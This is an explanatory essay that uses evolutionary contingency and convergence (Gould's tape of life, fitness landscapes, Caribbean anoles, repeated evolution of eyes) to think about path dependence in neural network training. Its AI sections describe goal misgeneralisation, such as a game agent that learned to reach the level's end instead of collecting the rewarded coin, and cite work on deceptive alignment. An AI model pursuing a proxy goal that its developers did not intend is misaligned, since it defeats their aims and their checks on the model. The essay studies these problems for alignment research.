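# Contingency and convergence in evolution as a guide to neural network training

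## Natural selection, gradient descent and the question of repeatable outcomes

Evolution by natural selection and the training of neural networks both build complicated things through many small changes. In evolution, the changes are genetic and have produced today's organisms over billions of years. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network until the network does some task well, such as recognising images or writing software. Nobody specifies either result in detail, and chance affects both processes at many points. Biologists have therefore long argued over whether evolution would produce the same results if it ran again. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, now ask the same question about training.

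### How evolution works

A genotype is an organism's genetic sequence, or the part of it that a biologist is studying. A phenotype is the organism's set of traits, from the shape of its enzymes to its body plan. The genotype–phenotype map is the rule by which genetic sequences produce traits. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) lists redundancy among the features that these maps share. Genotypes far outnumber phenotypes, so many sequences produce the same trait. Two populations can therefore evolve the same trait through different genetic changes.

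*The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review for cancer researchers, defines fitness as reproductive success. Fitness is always relative to a particular environment, and laboratory researchers often use a measure of growth as a proxy for it.

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reduces evolution to four basic processes. Mutation alters genetic sequences, and recombination shuffles existing variants into new combinations, as happens in sexual reproduction or when bacteria acquire genes from one another. These two processes supply the variation. Natural selection and genetic drift then determine what becomes of each variant. Selection is the systematic tendency of genotypes that suit the environment to leave more descendants. Drift is random fluctuation in how common each variant is, and it matters most in small populations.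 *Replaying Evolution* (American Scientist, 2017) illustrates drift with an experiment in which a researcher moves 1 per cent of the bacteria in each flask to a fresh one every day. A new mutation, however useful, can disappear if its carriers happen to be among the 99 per cent left behind.

Evolution combines deterministic selection with the random processes of mutation, recombination and drift. These processes are random in the sense that their events have causes but can't be usefully predicted. For example, an ultraviolet photon that strikes DNA may cause a particular mutation, but no useful theory could predict which photon will strike where. Selection does not make any outcome inevitable, even though it is deterministic. As Blount and colleagues point out, drift can spread a harmful mutation through an entire small population, and a beneficial mutation can die out even in a large population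 while few individuals carry it.

Identical populations in identical conditions can therefore diverge, because different mutations arise in them at different times and in different orders. The order matters largely because the effect of one mutation often depends on which others are present, a phenomenon called epistasis. An early chance mutation can thus change which later mutations are beneficial.

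### The fitness landscape

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright described this process using a picture that biologists still use, the fitness landscape. Each genotype is a point whose height represents its fitness, and genotypes that differ by a single mutation lie next to each other. A population is a cluster of these points. Selection tends to move the cluster uphill, while mutation and drift tend to scatter it.

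The simplest landscape has no epistasis, so every mutation adds or subtracts a fixed amount of fitness. It has a single peak, which makes the end point predictable. The route is not predictable, because a population *d* beneficial mutations away from the peak can acquire them in any order. This gives *d*! (that is, *d* × (*d* − 1) × … × 1) direct routes, each uphill at every step.

Epistasis removes some of the routes. In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues built all 32 combinations of five mutations in a bacterial gene for antibiotic resistance. Of the 5! = 120 direct routes from the original gene to the version with all five mutations, only 18 increased resistance at every step. On the others, at least one mutation didn't help when added to those already present. Srivastava and colleagues credit this experiment with starting the recent surge of work on measured landscapes. Stronger interactions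 can produce several peaks, for instance when two mutations are each harmful alone but beneficial together. A population may then be stuck on a low peak, where every single mutation reduces fitness, and where it ends up can depend on where it began.

The most serious of the picture's well-known faults is that it has too few dimensions. A hillside has two horizontal directions, while a stretch of DNA 1,000 letters long has 3,000 single-letter neighbours and more than 10^600 possible sequences. A peak that looks isolated when a biologist studies a few mutations may have an uphill path through a mutation the study left out. Østman and Adami caution that the image of hills and valleys shapes intuition, and that the effects of one or two genes may be too small a part of the landscape to predict how populations evolve.

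Measurements on a larger scale support the caution. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured the fitness of more than 260,000 genotypes of one metabolic enzyme in the presence of an antibiotic that targets it. They found that plenty of uphill paths led to the highest of the landscape's 514 peaks, although the usual intuition is that so many peaks would trap most populations at low fitness. Many starting points had uphill paths to several peaks, so chance events strongly influenced which one a population would climb. The researchers conclude that ruggedness in this landscape did more to make the result of adaptation hard to predict than to obstruct adaptation. The study covers one enzyme in one environment, and biologists do not yet know how typical this landscape is.

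The usual picture of a fitness landscape also leaves out changes in the environment, including those that organisms cause, which is why some biologists speak of a fitness "seascape". Populations do not always climb one step at a time, either. Recombination can bring together mutations that arose in different individuals. In a large population, a few carriers of a harmful mutation may survive long enough for a descendant to gain a second mutation that more than makes up for it, so the population crosses a fitness valley without ever moving into it as a whole. Finally, a landscape that maps genotype directly to fitness omits development, the process by which an embryo becomes an organism.

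### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input, such as an image. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of training data, and training adjusts the weights to make the loss small.

Gradient descent uses the gradient, a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient lowers the loss, provided the step is small enough. For example, if a network has one weight *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)², then at *w* = 5 the loss is 4 and the gradient is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6, and the loss falls to 2.56. Repeating the step brings the weight ever closer to 3.

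Real training sets are too large to go through in full before each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. Each update has the form

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∇*L*(batch),

where *η* is the step size and ∇*L*(batch) is the gradient of the loss on the current batch. Most large networks use refinements of this rule that also keep a running summary of past gradients.

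Machine-learning researchers picture training as movement over a loss landscape, where each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. This is Wright's fitness landscape turned upside down, since training moves downhill. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025) treats both fitness functions and the cost functions of neural networks as functions of very many variables whose high or low points some process has to find.

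Chance enters training mainly through the initial weights, which are drawn at random, and the order of the data, which is shuffled. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices, so two runs with the same seed give the same result if everything else is exactly equal. Changing the seed can have little effect on the final loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million weights, five for each comparison. The final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Five models are too few to rank these sources of chance, but either one alone produced nearly the full spread. Combining the predictions of several models still improved on a single model, which could not happen if they all made the same predictions.

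Developers can also choose the order of training examples deliberately, often from easy to hard, in a method called curriculum learning. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which the order affected both how fast a network learned and how well it handled new data. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) traces such effects to several sources, including stored summaries of past gradients and the path the weights have already taken through the loss landscape, and notes that researchers have no agreed test for telling these sources apart.

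### Behaviour outside the training data

A low loss means that a network performs well on data like those it trained on. In use, it will also meet other kinds of input, called out-of-distribution inputs, and the training data do not determine how it will respond to them. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) attribute this to underspecification, meaning that many weight settings may satisfy the training objective equally well, and some of them may solve the problem in quite different ways. Two networks with equal loss can therefore respond differently to a new input.

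The difference becomes more worrying when the system pursues something that resembles a goal. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reports on an agent that was rewarded in a video game if and only if it collected a coin. Throughout training, reaching the end of the level coincided with collecting the coin, and the agent learned to go to the end. The reward was correct, but the two goals called for much the same behaviour until the game changed. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes as pursuing a proxy goal that encourages similar behaviour to the intended goal in training but not in new environments.

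If training can produce either goal, it matters what determines the outcome and whether a second run would produce the same one.

### What would come out the same?

Biologists and alignment researchers both ask which features of the result would return if the process ran again. The answer depends on the level of description at which they compare outcomes. Biologists can compare organisms by fitness, function, the mechanism behind the function, or the exact genetic sequence. The corresponding levels for networks are loss, behaviour, internal mechanism and the exact weights. Repeatability is how often independent runs reach the same outcome at a stated level, and it can be high at one level and low at another. In their review of evolution experiments, Blount and colleagues report that differences between populations grow as the comparison moves from overall fitness to traits and then to genes.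 Populations with similar fitness in the environment where they evolved also commonly differ more when tested in another.

A small experiment found that neural networks can also behave alike while differing internally. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of networks on images of handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with identical weights, learned the same tasks in opposite orders, and then went through the same final training. In 16 pairs, the networks behaved alike by a standard Mutlu had set beforehand. Their internal representations, the patterns of activity through which they processed the images, still carried a measurable trace of the order in which they had learned the tasks, and the networks disagreed on about 3.1 per cent of predictions.

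What changes between the runs also matters. Chance is the variation in outcomes among runs that start from the same state under the same conditions. Contingency is the dependence of an outcome on earlier events or starting conditions that could have been different. Training one network design repeatedly with new seeds mostly measures chance, whereas reversing the order of tasks, as Mutlu did, tests for contingency.

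In alignment research, the usual term for contingency in training is path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define it as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training process. They build on Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), which treated high and low path dependence as two plausible accounts of machine learning. If path dependence is high, what a network learns early shapes what it can easily learn later, and small changes in procedure may lead to a model that generalises differently. If it is low, later training replaces the early structures, and different runs produce much the same model. Hebbar and Hubinger did not commit to either view and expected the answer to vary with the task and the type of network.

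If path dependence is high, what developers learn by checking a model's goals halfway through training would probably still hold at the end, and an early correction would probably last. But a second company that followed nearly the same recipe could get a model with different goals. If path dependence is low, one run would be a good guide to the next, but an early check might reveal little about the finished model. Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish consistency over time within a run from consistency between runs, and leave open whether more of one means less of the other.

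Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how training history influences goals. They trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and gave most of them a second stage of training with another object as the goal. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, a choice it had never faced in this part of the study, and recorded which one it reached first. The tests covered 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects. A simple score for each object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, and where the two goals shared a colour or shape, swapping the order of the stages could significantly change what the agent finally preferred. They trained only one agent on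 each sequence of stages, so chance may account for part of the difference between any two agents. The mazes are also far simpler than anything a commercial AI system deals with.

These experiments are cheap because the networks are small. The largest models cost so much to train that developers can seldom repeat a full run just to see what varies. This is one reason researchers turn to evolution, the only other process known to have produced complex minds. Researchers have also spent decades debating and testing whether evolution repeats itself. Much of this work was prompted by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who in 1989 imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again.

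## Gould's tape of life and the meanings of contingency

Gould's thought experiment grew out of fossils from the Burgess Shale in British Columbia. The animals lived about 508 million years ago, soon after the Cambrian explosion, when animals with hard parts first appear in the fossil record. The rocks preserve soft bodies as well as shells, which is rare. Charles Walcott, who found the site in 1909, classified its animals in familiar groups. In the 1970s and 1980s, Harry Whittington and his former students Derek Briggs and Simon Conway Morris re-examined them and concluded that many belonged to no living group. In *Wonderful Life*, Gould (1989) based an argument about the whole history of life on their work.

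### Gould's argument

Gould's argument starts from the variety of the Burgess animals. He separated diversity, the number of species, from disparity, the range of body plans. He argued that today's oceans hold many more species than the Burgess sea did, but that those species share far fewer body plans. Whittington and his colleagues had reconstructed some 25 basic body plans among the arthropods, the group that now includes insects, spiders and crabs. Four led to groups that flourished and the rest died out, a loss Gould called "decimation".

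Gould recognised that heavy losses alone would not make history unpredictable, because better-built animals would survive every time. He therefore also argued that nobody has evidence that the survivors were better built. Their survival cannot count as evidence, because superior design is meant to explain it. A biologist would have to find the advantage in an animal's anatomy without relying on knowing which animals survived. Gould's example was *Anomalocaris*, the largest predator of its time, which had a circular jaw that worked like a nutcracker. One could easily blame its extinction on the jaw's inability to close completely, but if it had survived, one could just as easily have credited the jaw. Apart from the trilobites, each arthropod group that survived had only one or two representatives in the Burgess Shale, and Gould saw nothing that marked them for success.

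Gould's conclusion about replays follows if survival was a matter of luck. Suppose that 10 of 100 body plans survive. There are more than 17 trillion possible sets of ten, so a second run would almost certainly produce a different set and therefore a different later history. Gould thought the chance that anything like human intelligence would evolve again was vanishingly small, but he suspected that the origin of life was chemically necessary. In his view, each step in history has a cause, so history is not purely random and a historian can explain the result afterwards. But the result depends on so many improbable steps that nobody could have predicted it at the start.

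Gould's argument is weakest where it moves from "no evident superiority" to "luck". Failing to find an advantage in fossils half a billion years old does not show that there was none, and Gould admitted that he did not know for sure that the decimation was a lottery. He also argued for contingency on the grounds that a species may survive a mass extinction because of a feature that evolved for some other use. When ponds dry up, even the best-adapted pond fish die, while a lungfish may live. The lungfish's advantage in a drought had little to do with success in normal times.

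### What happened to the "weird wonders"

Later work on the fossils weakened Gould's claim about variety. Briggs (2015), in *Extraordinary fossils reveal the nature of Cambrian life*, describes how palaeontologists classified *Opabinia*, an animal with five eyes and a long proboscis. Whittington could not place it in any living group. Palaeontologists now put it on the stem of the arthropods, meaning a side branch that split off before the last common ancestor of all living arthropods. *Hallucigenia*, another of Gould's "weird wonders", turned out to be a spiny lobopod, a soft-legged relative of living groups.

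Much of this came from a change of method. Whittington's team had focused on what made each animal unusual, whereas cladistics infers relationships from newly evolved features that animals share. Briggs and Fortey (2005) report in *Wonderful strife* that cladistic analyses since 1989 have placed most of the puzzling Cambrian animals in the stem groups of living ones. Researchers also began to measure disparity directly. According to Briggs, they found that it rose quickly in the Cambrian, but to a level not significantly higher than at later times.

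It is therefore hard to argue that the Cambrian seas held a hundred unrelated designs competing for ten places. But luck may still have decided which lineages survived. Briggs still describes today's animals as a winnowed sample, from which many intermediate forms have disappeared. *Opabinia*'s relationship to the arthropods does not explain why its lineage died out and others survived. A replay with different survivors would have gone differently, though perhaps by less than Gould imagined. Conway Morris also objected to Gould's argument, on separate grounds. According to Foote's review of his book, he accepted that contingency exists but disputed its importance, because he thought that evolution repeatedly arrives at similar ways of life.

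### Two ways to replay the tape

Gould was inconsistent about how the replay should begin. In some passages the tape runs again from "an identical starting point", while in others it runs again after a slight change to an early event. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty showed that these are two different claims.

Beatty calls one of them the unpredictability version. Identical ancestors in identical environments may evolve differently, purely by chance.

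The other is the causal-dependence version, in which outcomes depend on where a lineage began. Beatty contrasts this with a marble lying at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so you can't tell from its position where it started. Whales, by contrast, still show signs of their ancestry. Like fish, they have no legs, but they descend from four-legged animals and still have small remnants of a pelvis. Natural selection had different variations to work on in the ancestors of whales than in the ancestors of fish.

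The two versions are compatible. Together they mean that earlier states are necessary, or nearly so, for a particular outcome but do not guarantee it. Both conflict with the view that natural selection in a given environment leads to the same result whatever the starting point. One can also lead to the other, since the mutations that two identical populations acquire by chance may restrict what each can evolve next.

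Scholars disagree about which version Gould had in mind. Blount and colleagues think he leaned towards slight alterations at the outset. Beatty, in a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, argues for identical starts and cites a passage in which Gould imagines a second decimation of the intact Burgess fauna. Wong, in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, quotes a 1979 letter in which Gould wrote of starting again from the same initial conditions, although he finds both versions in the book. Beatty's better argument is that the two kinds of replay would show different things. Removing *Pikaia*, an early relative and possibly an ancestor of the vertebrates, before replaying the tape would show how much depended on its survival. Showing whether it survived by luck would require repeated runs from a time before the decimation.

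Identical starts can lead to different results even if the laws of nature are deterministic, because "identical" usually means identical in the respects that someone has described or controlled. Two flasks of cloned bacteria, for example, still differ in the positions of their molecules. Neural networks are a more exact example, because two training runs can differ only in their random seeds. Their starts are identical only if the description leaves out the seed.

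### Path dependence and its causes

Wong objects that causal dependence alone does not make an outcome contingent, because the outcome must depend on something that might not have happened. The form of whales may depend on their four-legged ancestors, but if evolution was bound to produce those ancestors, and then whales, the outcome could not have been otherwise.

The philosopher Eric Desjardins builds this requirement into his account in *Historicity in biology*. He argues that historical processes retain information from the past, which requires both divergent outcomes and causal dependence on what came before. In his later work, as Blount and colleagues summarise it, a path-dependent system has several possible paths from an initial state and several possible outcomes, and the path taken changes the probability of each outcome. Ereshefsky (2014) notes in *Species, Historicity, and Path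 Dependency* that Desjardins distinguishes path dependence from dependence on initial conditions. Even when runs begin alike, events along the way matter, and they may rule an outcome out or make it inevitable.

A standard example from probability theory has all of these properties. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The proportion of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Every run begins with the same two balls and follows the same rule, but early draws have large effects because they change the odds for all the later ones. If the first ball is red, for example, the urn then holds two red and one blue, and the chance of drawing red again is two-thirds.

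Besides path dependence, Gould wanted to establish that natural selection within populations cannot explain the largest patterns in the history of life, such as which major groups survive mass extinctions. McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, reply that contingency is not enough to prove this, because natural selection can itself be a source of contingency. Its results depend on which heritable traits a population contains and on whether they arise in an environment that favours them. They distinguish source-independent accounts of contingency, in which outcomes could have differed, from source-dependent accounts, which also specify the process responsible. Gould's argument requires a source outside ordinary selection, such as an asteroid impact.

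The same distinction applies to training. Two networks may behave differently because of their initial weights, the order of their data or a decision by their developers. A developer who wants consistent results needs to know which of these caused the difference, and cannot tell from the difference alone.

### What an experiment can detect

*Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* (Xie, Pu and colleagues, 2021) defines these terms for use in experiments. Chance is present when more than one outcome has a probability above zero from a given starting point. Contingency is present when those probabilities differ between starting points, or change with later conditions. An outcome is necessary when neither applies, so that every run from every starting point reaches it. Chance and contingency can each occur without the other. For example, if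 one ancestor always evolves a trait and another never does, there is contingency without chance.

What an experimenter can learn depends on the number of starting points and the number of runs from each. Xie and colleagues compare four designs:

| Design | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| One run from one start | Neither chance nor contingency |
| Many runs from one start | Chance, but not contingency |
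| One run from each of many starts | Necessity or its absence, but not whether chance or contingency caused the variation |
| Many runs from each of many starts | Chance, contingency and necessity |

We can't tell from a single run whether its outcome was inevitable or a fluke. The history of life is a single run, and so is the training of a large model that nobody repeats. Repeating a run from the same start reveals the role of chance, but not what would have happened from a different start. With only one run from each of several starts, differences in outcome may come from the different starts or from chance alone. Brown and Young's maze study had this design, with one agent for each sequence of goals.

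A formula from probability theory expresses the distinction in numbers. Variance measures how spread out a set of outcomes is, as the average squared distance from their mean. Let *Y* be the outcome of a run, and let *S* be its starting point. Then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*]).

The first term on the right is the average variance among runs from the same start, which is due to chance. The second is the variance among the average outcomes of different starts, which is due to contingency.

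Suppose that two ancestors are equally common, and that a trait evolves with probability 0.9 from one and 0.1 from the other. Let *Y* be 1 if the trait evolves and 0 if it does not. When the trait evolves with probability *p*, *Y* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.09 for each ancestor, so chance contributes 0.09 to the total variance. The averages for the two ancestors, 0.9 and 0.1, are each 0.4 from the overall average of 0.5, so contingency contributes 0.4² = 0.16, for a total of 0.25. If the trait instead evolves with probability 0.5 from either ancestor, the total is still 0.25, but all of it comes from chance. The trait appears in about half of all runs in both cases, so we cannot distinguish them by its overall frequency.

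Repeated runs from each starting point can separate contingency from chance. If an experimenter draws starting points at random and runs each one *n* times, the expected variance between the starting points' averages is the contingency term plus the chance term divided by *n*. With one run each, this variance is 0.25 in both cases. With ten runs each, it is 0.16 + 0.009 = 0.169 in the case with contingency and 0.025 in the case without.

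These shares depend on which starting points the experimenter includes, so they are not fixed properties of a trait. If nine-tenths of the runs began from the ancestor whose probability of evolving the trait is 0.9, chance would still contribute 0.09, but contingency would fall from 0.16 to about 0.058. For this reason, Wong (2019) argues in *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies* that any claim about contingency should state the range of scenarios it covers. He applies the point to Gould, who accepted that some traits evolve repeatedly once a lineage's pattern of development has become fixed, but thought the pattern itself could easily have been different.

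The choice of *Y* also matters, because function can be repeatable when sequence is not. When Xie and colleagues selected proteins for functions from the protein family's history, every protein acquired the function it was selected for, but mostly through different mutations. Their own measure uses ratios of genetic variance, so the effects of chance and contingency multiply rather than add.

The shares also depend on when the experimenter restarts the process. In the urn, every run begins with the same two balls, so all the variation in the final proportion of red is chance. If someone instead runs many urns for one draw and then restarts each resulting state many times, one-third of the variance lies between starting points and counts as contingency. If the restart comes after ten draws, the share is five-sixths. Biologists can look for the same shift in evolution by restarting it from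 frozen samples of several ages, in what they call an analytic replay experiment. Developers can do something similar with copies of a network saved during training.

Xie and colleagues point out that studies of wild species rarely include several lineages that started with the same genotype, and that the lineages seldom evolve under identical conditions. Biologists therefore have to judge from much less controlled evidence whether a resemblance between two wild species was to be expected.

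## What convergent evolution is evidence for

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar traits in different lineages. It is the main evidence from nature that evolution would produce similar results if it were rerun, because each lineage that evolves the trait looks like a separate run of the same process. But all the lineages share a planet and a distant ancestor, so biologists disagree about how separate the runs are.

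### Conway Morris's case

Simon Conway Morris, who helped to re-examine the Burgess Shale fossils, argues that only a few designs are workable and that natural selection repeatedly produces them. He wrote that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited" (quoted by Blount and colleagues).

Eyes are the standard example. A camera eye uses a single lens to focus light onto a layer of light-sensitive cells. Vertebrates, octopuses and some jellyfish evolved such eyes separately, and Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, points out that a group of single-celled plankton did too. At least 49 animal lineages evolved organs for detecting light, and each of the six main types arose at least five times, according to counts by the palaeontologist George McGhee that Orgogozo (2015) cites in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*.

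Echolocation is another example. Bats and toothed whales both find prey by making sounds and interpreting the echoes. Such abilities may recur because, as Powell and Mariscal (2015) suggest in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, only a few kinds of energy, such as light and sound, can give an animal a detailed picture of its surroundings.

Whole bodies converge as well. Ichthyosaurs were reptiles and dolphins are mammals, but both evolved the streamlined shape of a fast fish. Australia's marsupials match mammals elsewhere in 13 cases, including the wolf, the anteater and the flying squirrel. Madagascar's frogs include burrowers, tree-dwellers and species adapted to fast streams, and Conway Morris notes that they closely resemble frogs in Asia, even as tadpoles.

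Researchers have tested in a few cases whether a design that evolved repeatedly is also the best one. Many unrelated animals swim by sending ripples along a long fin, and the length of a ripple is consistently about 20 times its average amplitude. Orgogozo describes simulations and robotic fins in which that ratio gave the highest speed and the greatest force.

Conway Morris argues that the ancestors these traits depended on were convergent too, in reply to the objection that those ancestors could easily never have existed. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the theropods, the two-legged dinosaurs from which birds descend. In the Triassic period, other reptiles evolved bodies so similar to theropods' that palaeontologists mistook some of them for dinosaurs. He makes a related argument about nervous systems, many of whose components are older than nerves. Plants,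 for example, make acetylcholine, which carries signals between nerve cells. He has concluded that something very like a human was inevitable.

The argument about components is weaker than the one about theropods. If the parts of a nervous system already existed, a nervous system was more likely to evolve, but we don't know how likely. Blount and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the wider case: that the same selective conditions recur, that these conditions have few good solutions, and that populations inevitably evolve them.

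### Lizards on four islands

A collection of striking examples cannot show how common convergence is. Caribbean anoles, small lizards of the genus *Anolis*, provide a better test because biologists can measure nearly every species and count both matches and exceptions. According to UC Davis' *Lizards show evolution's predictability*, anoles began to colonise Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico about 40 million years ago. The islands have similar climates and vegetation, and on each the lizards evolved into specialists for particular habitats, which biologists call ecomorphs. Twig anoles, for instance, have short legs, a grasping tail and a slow, creeping walk.

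*Revisiting Losos et al. 1998* (Sridhar, 2020) recounts how Jonathan Losos and colleagues used body measurements and the lizards' family tree to show that the ecomorphs had evolved independently on the four islands, rather than each evolving once and spreading from island to island. But a group with so many species should also produce some lookalikes by chance, so Mahler, Ingram and colleagues (2013), in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations*, tested whether the islands' lizards as a whole were more alike than expected by chance. They measured traits in 100 of the 119 species, including body, leg and tail length and the number of scales on the toe pads.

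Losos, a co-author, describes the two tests in Anole Annals' *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (2013). The first matched each species with the most similar one on any other island. On average, the measurements of these pairs differed much less than in simulations of evolution by chance. The second used the family tree to estimate the smallest number of adaptive peaks, or favoured body forms, that could account for the measurements. Unrelated lineages had moved to the same peak far more often than expected by chance.

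The match is incomplete. Jamaica has no grass-bush anoles, and neither Jamaica nor Puerto Rico has the ecomorph that specialises in tree trunks. Cuba's group of large, snail-crushing anoles and Hispaniola's leaf-litter anole have no counterparts on other islands. Mahler and colleagues think the size of an island affects which peaks its lizards reach. In *Lookalike Lizards and the Predictability of Evolution*, Yong (2013) quotes the biologist Dolph Schluter, who called the study one of the best examples of evolution repeating itself, "at least when beginning with similar ancestral material".

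### Same niche, different anatomy

The aye-aye and the woodpecker both eat grubs that live inside wood, but their ancestors had very different anatomy. A woodpecker hammers through the wood with its beak and pulls the grub out with a long, bristly tongue. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, chisels through with its teeth and pulls the grub out with a long, flexible finger. Birds have no teeth or hands and primates have no beaks, so each lineage adapted the parts it had. Blount and colleagues say that calling the two animals convergent misses the point, because they share a way of life but not the anatomy behind it.

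New Zealand is a larger example. It has no native land mammals apart from bats, and its wildlife evolved to look unlike wildlife anywhere else. It once had moas, giant eagles and flightless wrens, and it still has kiwis, a flightless parrot and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground.

Biologists usually notice convergence after the fact, so they seldom know how many lineages faced the same conditions and failed to converge. Sabre teeth, for example, evolved at least five times among meat-eating mammals. The trait is highly repeatable if six lineages faced the conditions that favour it, but a rare response if 500 did. Blount and colleagues add that it would be easy to list animals and plants with no counterpart, including elephants, chameleons, octopuses and the platypus.

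Explanations after the fact can also be too easy. Many animals in snowy places are white, apparently for camouflage, but the snow flea, a tiny insect-like animal that lives on snow, is dark. Orgogozo notes that biologists have to turn to other causes to explain its color, such as a lack of predators and the warmth a dark body absorbs from sunlight.

### Convergence that depends on a shared ancestor

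A trait that has evolved many times may still not be likely to evolve in a replay of evolution. Plants evolved into trees many times, for example, and many trees are more closely related to herbs and shrubs than to other trees. But all these lineages are vascular plants, which have internal tissue for carrying water and sugars. Vascular plants arose only once, more than 400 million years ago, and the first of them were small and had no leaves or roots. Trees therefore evolved convergently among plants that already had vascular tissue, but a replay in which that tissue never evolved might have no trees.

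If a trait cannot evolve without a certain precursor, its probability in a replay is

P(trait) = P(precursor) × P(trait | precursor).

Repeated origins of a trait in lineages that already have its precursor are evidence of how likely the trait is once the precursor exists, not of how likely the precursor was to evolve. Suppose vascular tissue evolves in one replay in 100, and trees then almost always follow. Trees would appear in about 1 per cent of replays, but a botanist in any of those replays would find that trees had evolved dozens of times, and might easily conclude that they were inevitable.

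Powell and Mariscal apply this reasoning to convergence in general. They call an outcome radically contingent if it depends on events that would not happen in the vast majority of alternative histories. They use "Gouldian repetition" for cases where lineages repeatedly evolve a trait because they inherited the same radically contingent system of development, and "true convergence" for the other cases. Gould expected Gouldian repetition, so it cannot be evidence against his view.

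This is why they reject the anoles as a test of Gould's view. The lizards live on separate islands, but they began with nearly the same genes and pattern of development. Shared development makes the same changes available to each lineage, so the repetition may partly reflect which variations arise most readily. The anoles are still good evidence that evolution repeats itself from similar starting points, but they can't show what would happen from a different one. A similar doubt arises when separately trained neural networks that share a design and training data develop the same internal features.

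The number of times a trait has evolved is therefore a poor guide. Insects and spiders have evolved to resemble ants more than 70 times, but this could happen only in a world with ants. More than 20 groups of plants have evolved flowers specialised for pollination by beetles, which also requires beetles to exist. Vessels for carrying water have evolved far fewer times, but Powell and Mariscal consider them better evidence because the physics of moving water is the same everywhere. They look for specific traits that evolved through independent developmental mechanisms and whose preconditions are common.

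Image-forming eyes do well on all three counts, although the second is open to a serious objection. Vertebrates and insects both use a gene called *Pax-6* to start eye development, and their common ancestor probably had the types of light-sensitive cells that they still use. Powell and Mariscal reply that this ancestor probably did not have complex eyes, and that *Pax-6* does not determine the features that make eyes alike, such as the arrangement of lens and retina. They leave open whether light-sensitive cells would evolve again. Like trees, complex eyes may therefore be very likely to evolve once the precursor exists, and of unknown probability before that.

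Comparisons across species fit this account. Blount and colleagues report that closely related species evolve in similar ways more often than distant relatives do, and that their convergence more often involves the same gene.

### How the level of description changes the answer

Which earlier traits trees needed in order to evolve depends on how we define a tree. If a tree is any tall, long-lived plant with a trunk, tree ferns and palms count, and the precursor is vascular tissue. If the trunk must also thicken by adding rings of wood, only seed plants count among living plants. If any tall land plant counts, something quite unlike an oak might have filled the role in a world without vascular plants. A broader definition makes the trait more likely to evolve again, but also makes its recurrence less informative.

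Hearing shows the same trade-off. Insects evolved ears with a vibrating membrane more than 20 times, on their bodies, legs and wings, and vertebrates evolved a similar structure using very different developmental machinery. Powell and Mariscal take this as evidence that such ears are robust. Hearing defined more widely, as any specialised ability to detect vibrations and act on them, would be more robust still, because many other structures could provide it. Similarly, animals, plants, fungi and bacteria have all evolved antifreeze proteins, which stop ice from damaging their cells, but only a handful of lineages evolved the type II protein.

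Some disputes over convergence arise because people don't say how close a resemblance they mean. McGhee predicted that any large, fast swimmers in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. If he meant only that they would be streamlined, Gould would probably have agreed, since Gould accepted that physics constrains general form. If McGhee meant a closer resemblance, there is little evidence for it. The animals that look like dolphins in detail are all vertebrates, whereas squid are streamlined but otherwise look nothing like a shark.

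The herpetologist Kevin de Queiroz raised this issue about the anoles in a comment on Losos's article. He thought Gould would have denied that the same species would evolve again, but might not have denied that the same ecomorphs would. Luke Mahler replied that Gould had also applied his argument to later and smaller episodes, including the evolution of mammals and predatory birds, and would probably have expected a weaker match than the lizards show.

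Orgogozo compares evolution to a gas, in which physicists can predict the pressure but not the path of any one molecule. She argues that biologists need concepts broad enough to cover many cases but precise enough to be informative. "Streamlined" may be such a concept for fast swimmers, whereas "adapted to water" is too vague to be worth predicting.

### When genes converge too

Biologists have had no general rule for when similar traits will come from similar genes. Early studies of echolocating mammals reported convergent changes across the genome. Later work found little genome-wide convergence beyond the matches that would occur anyway.

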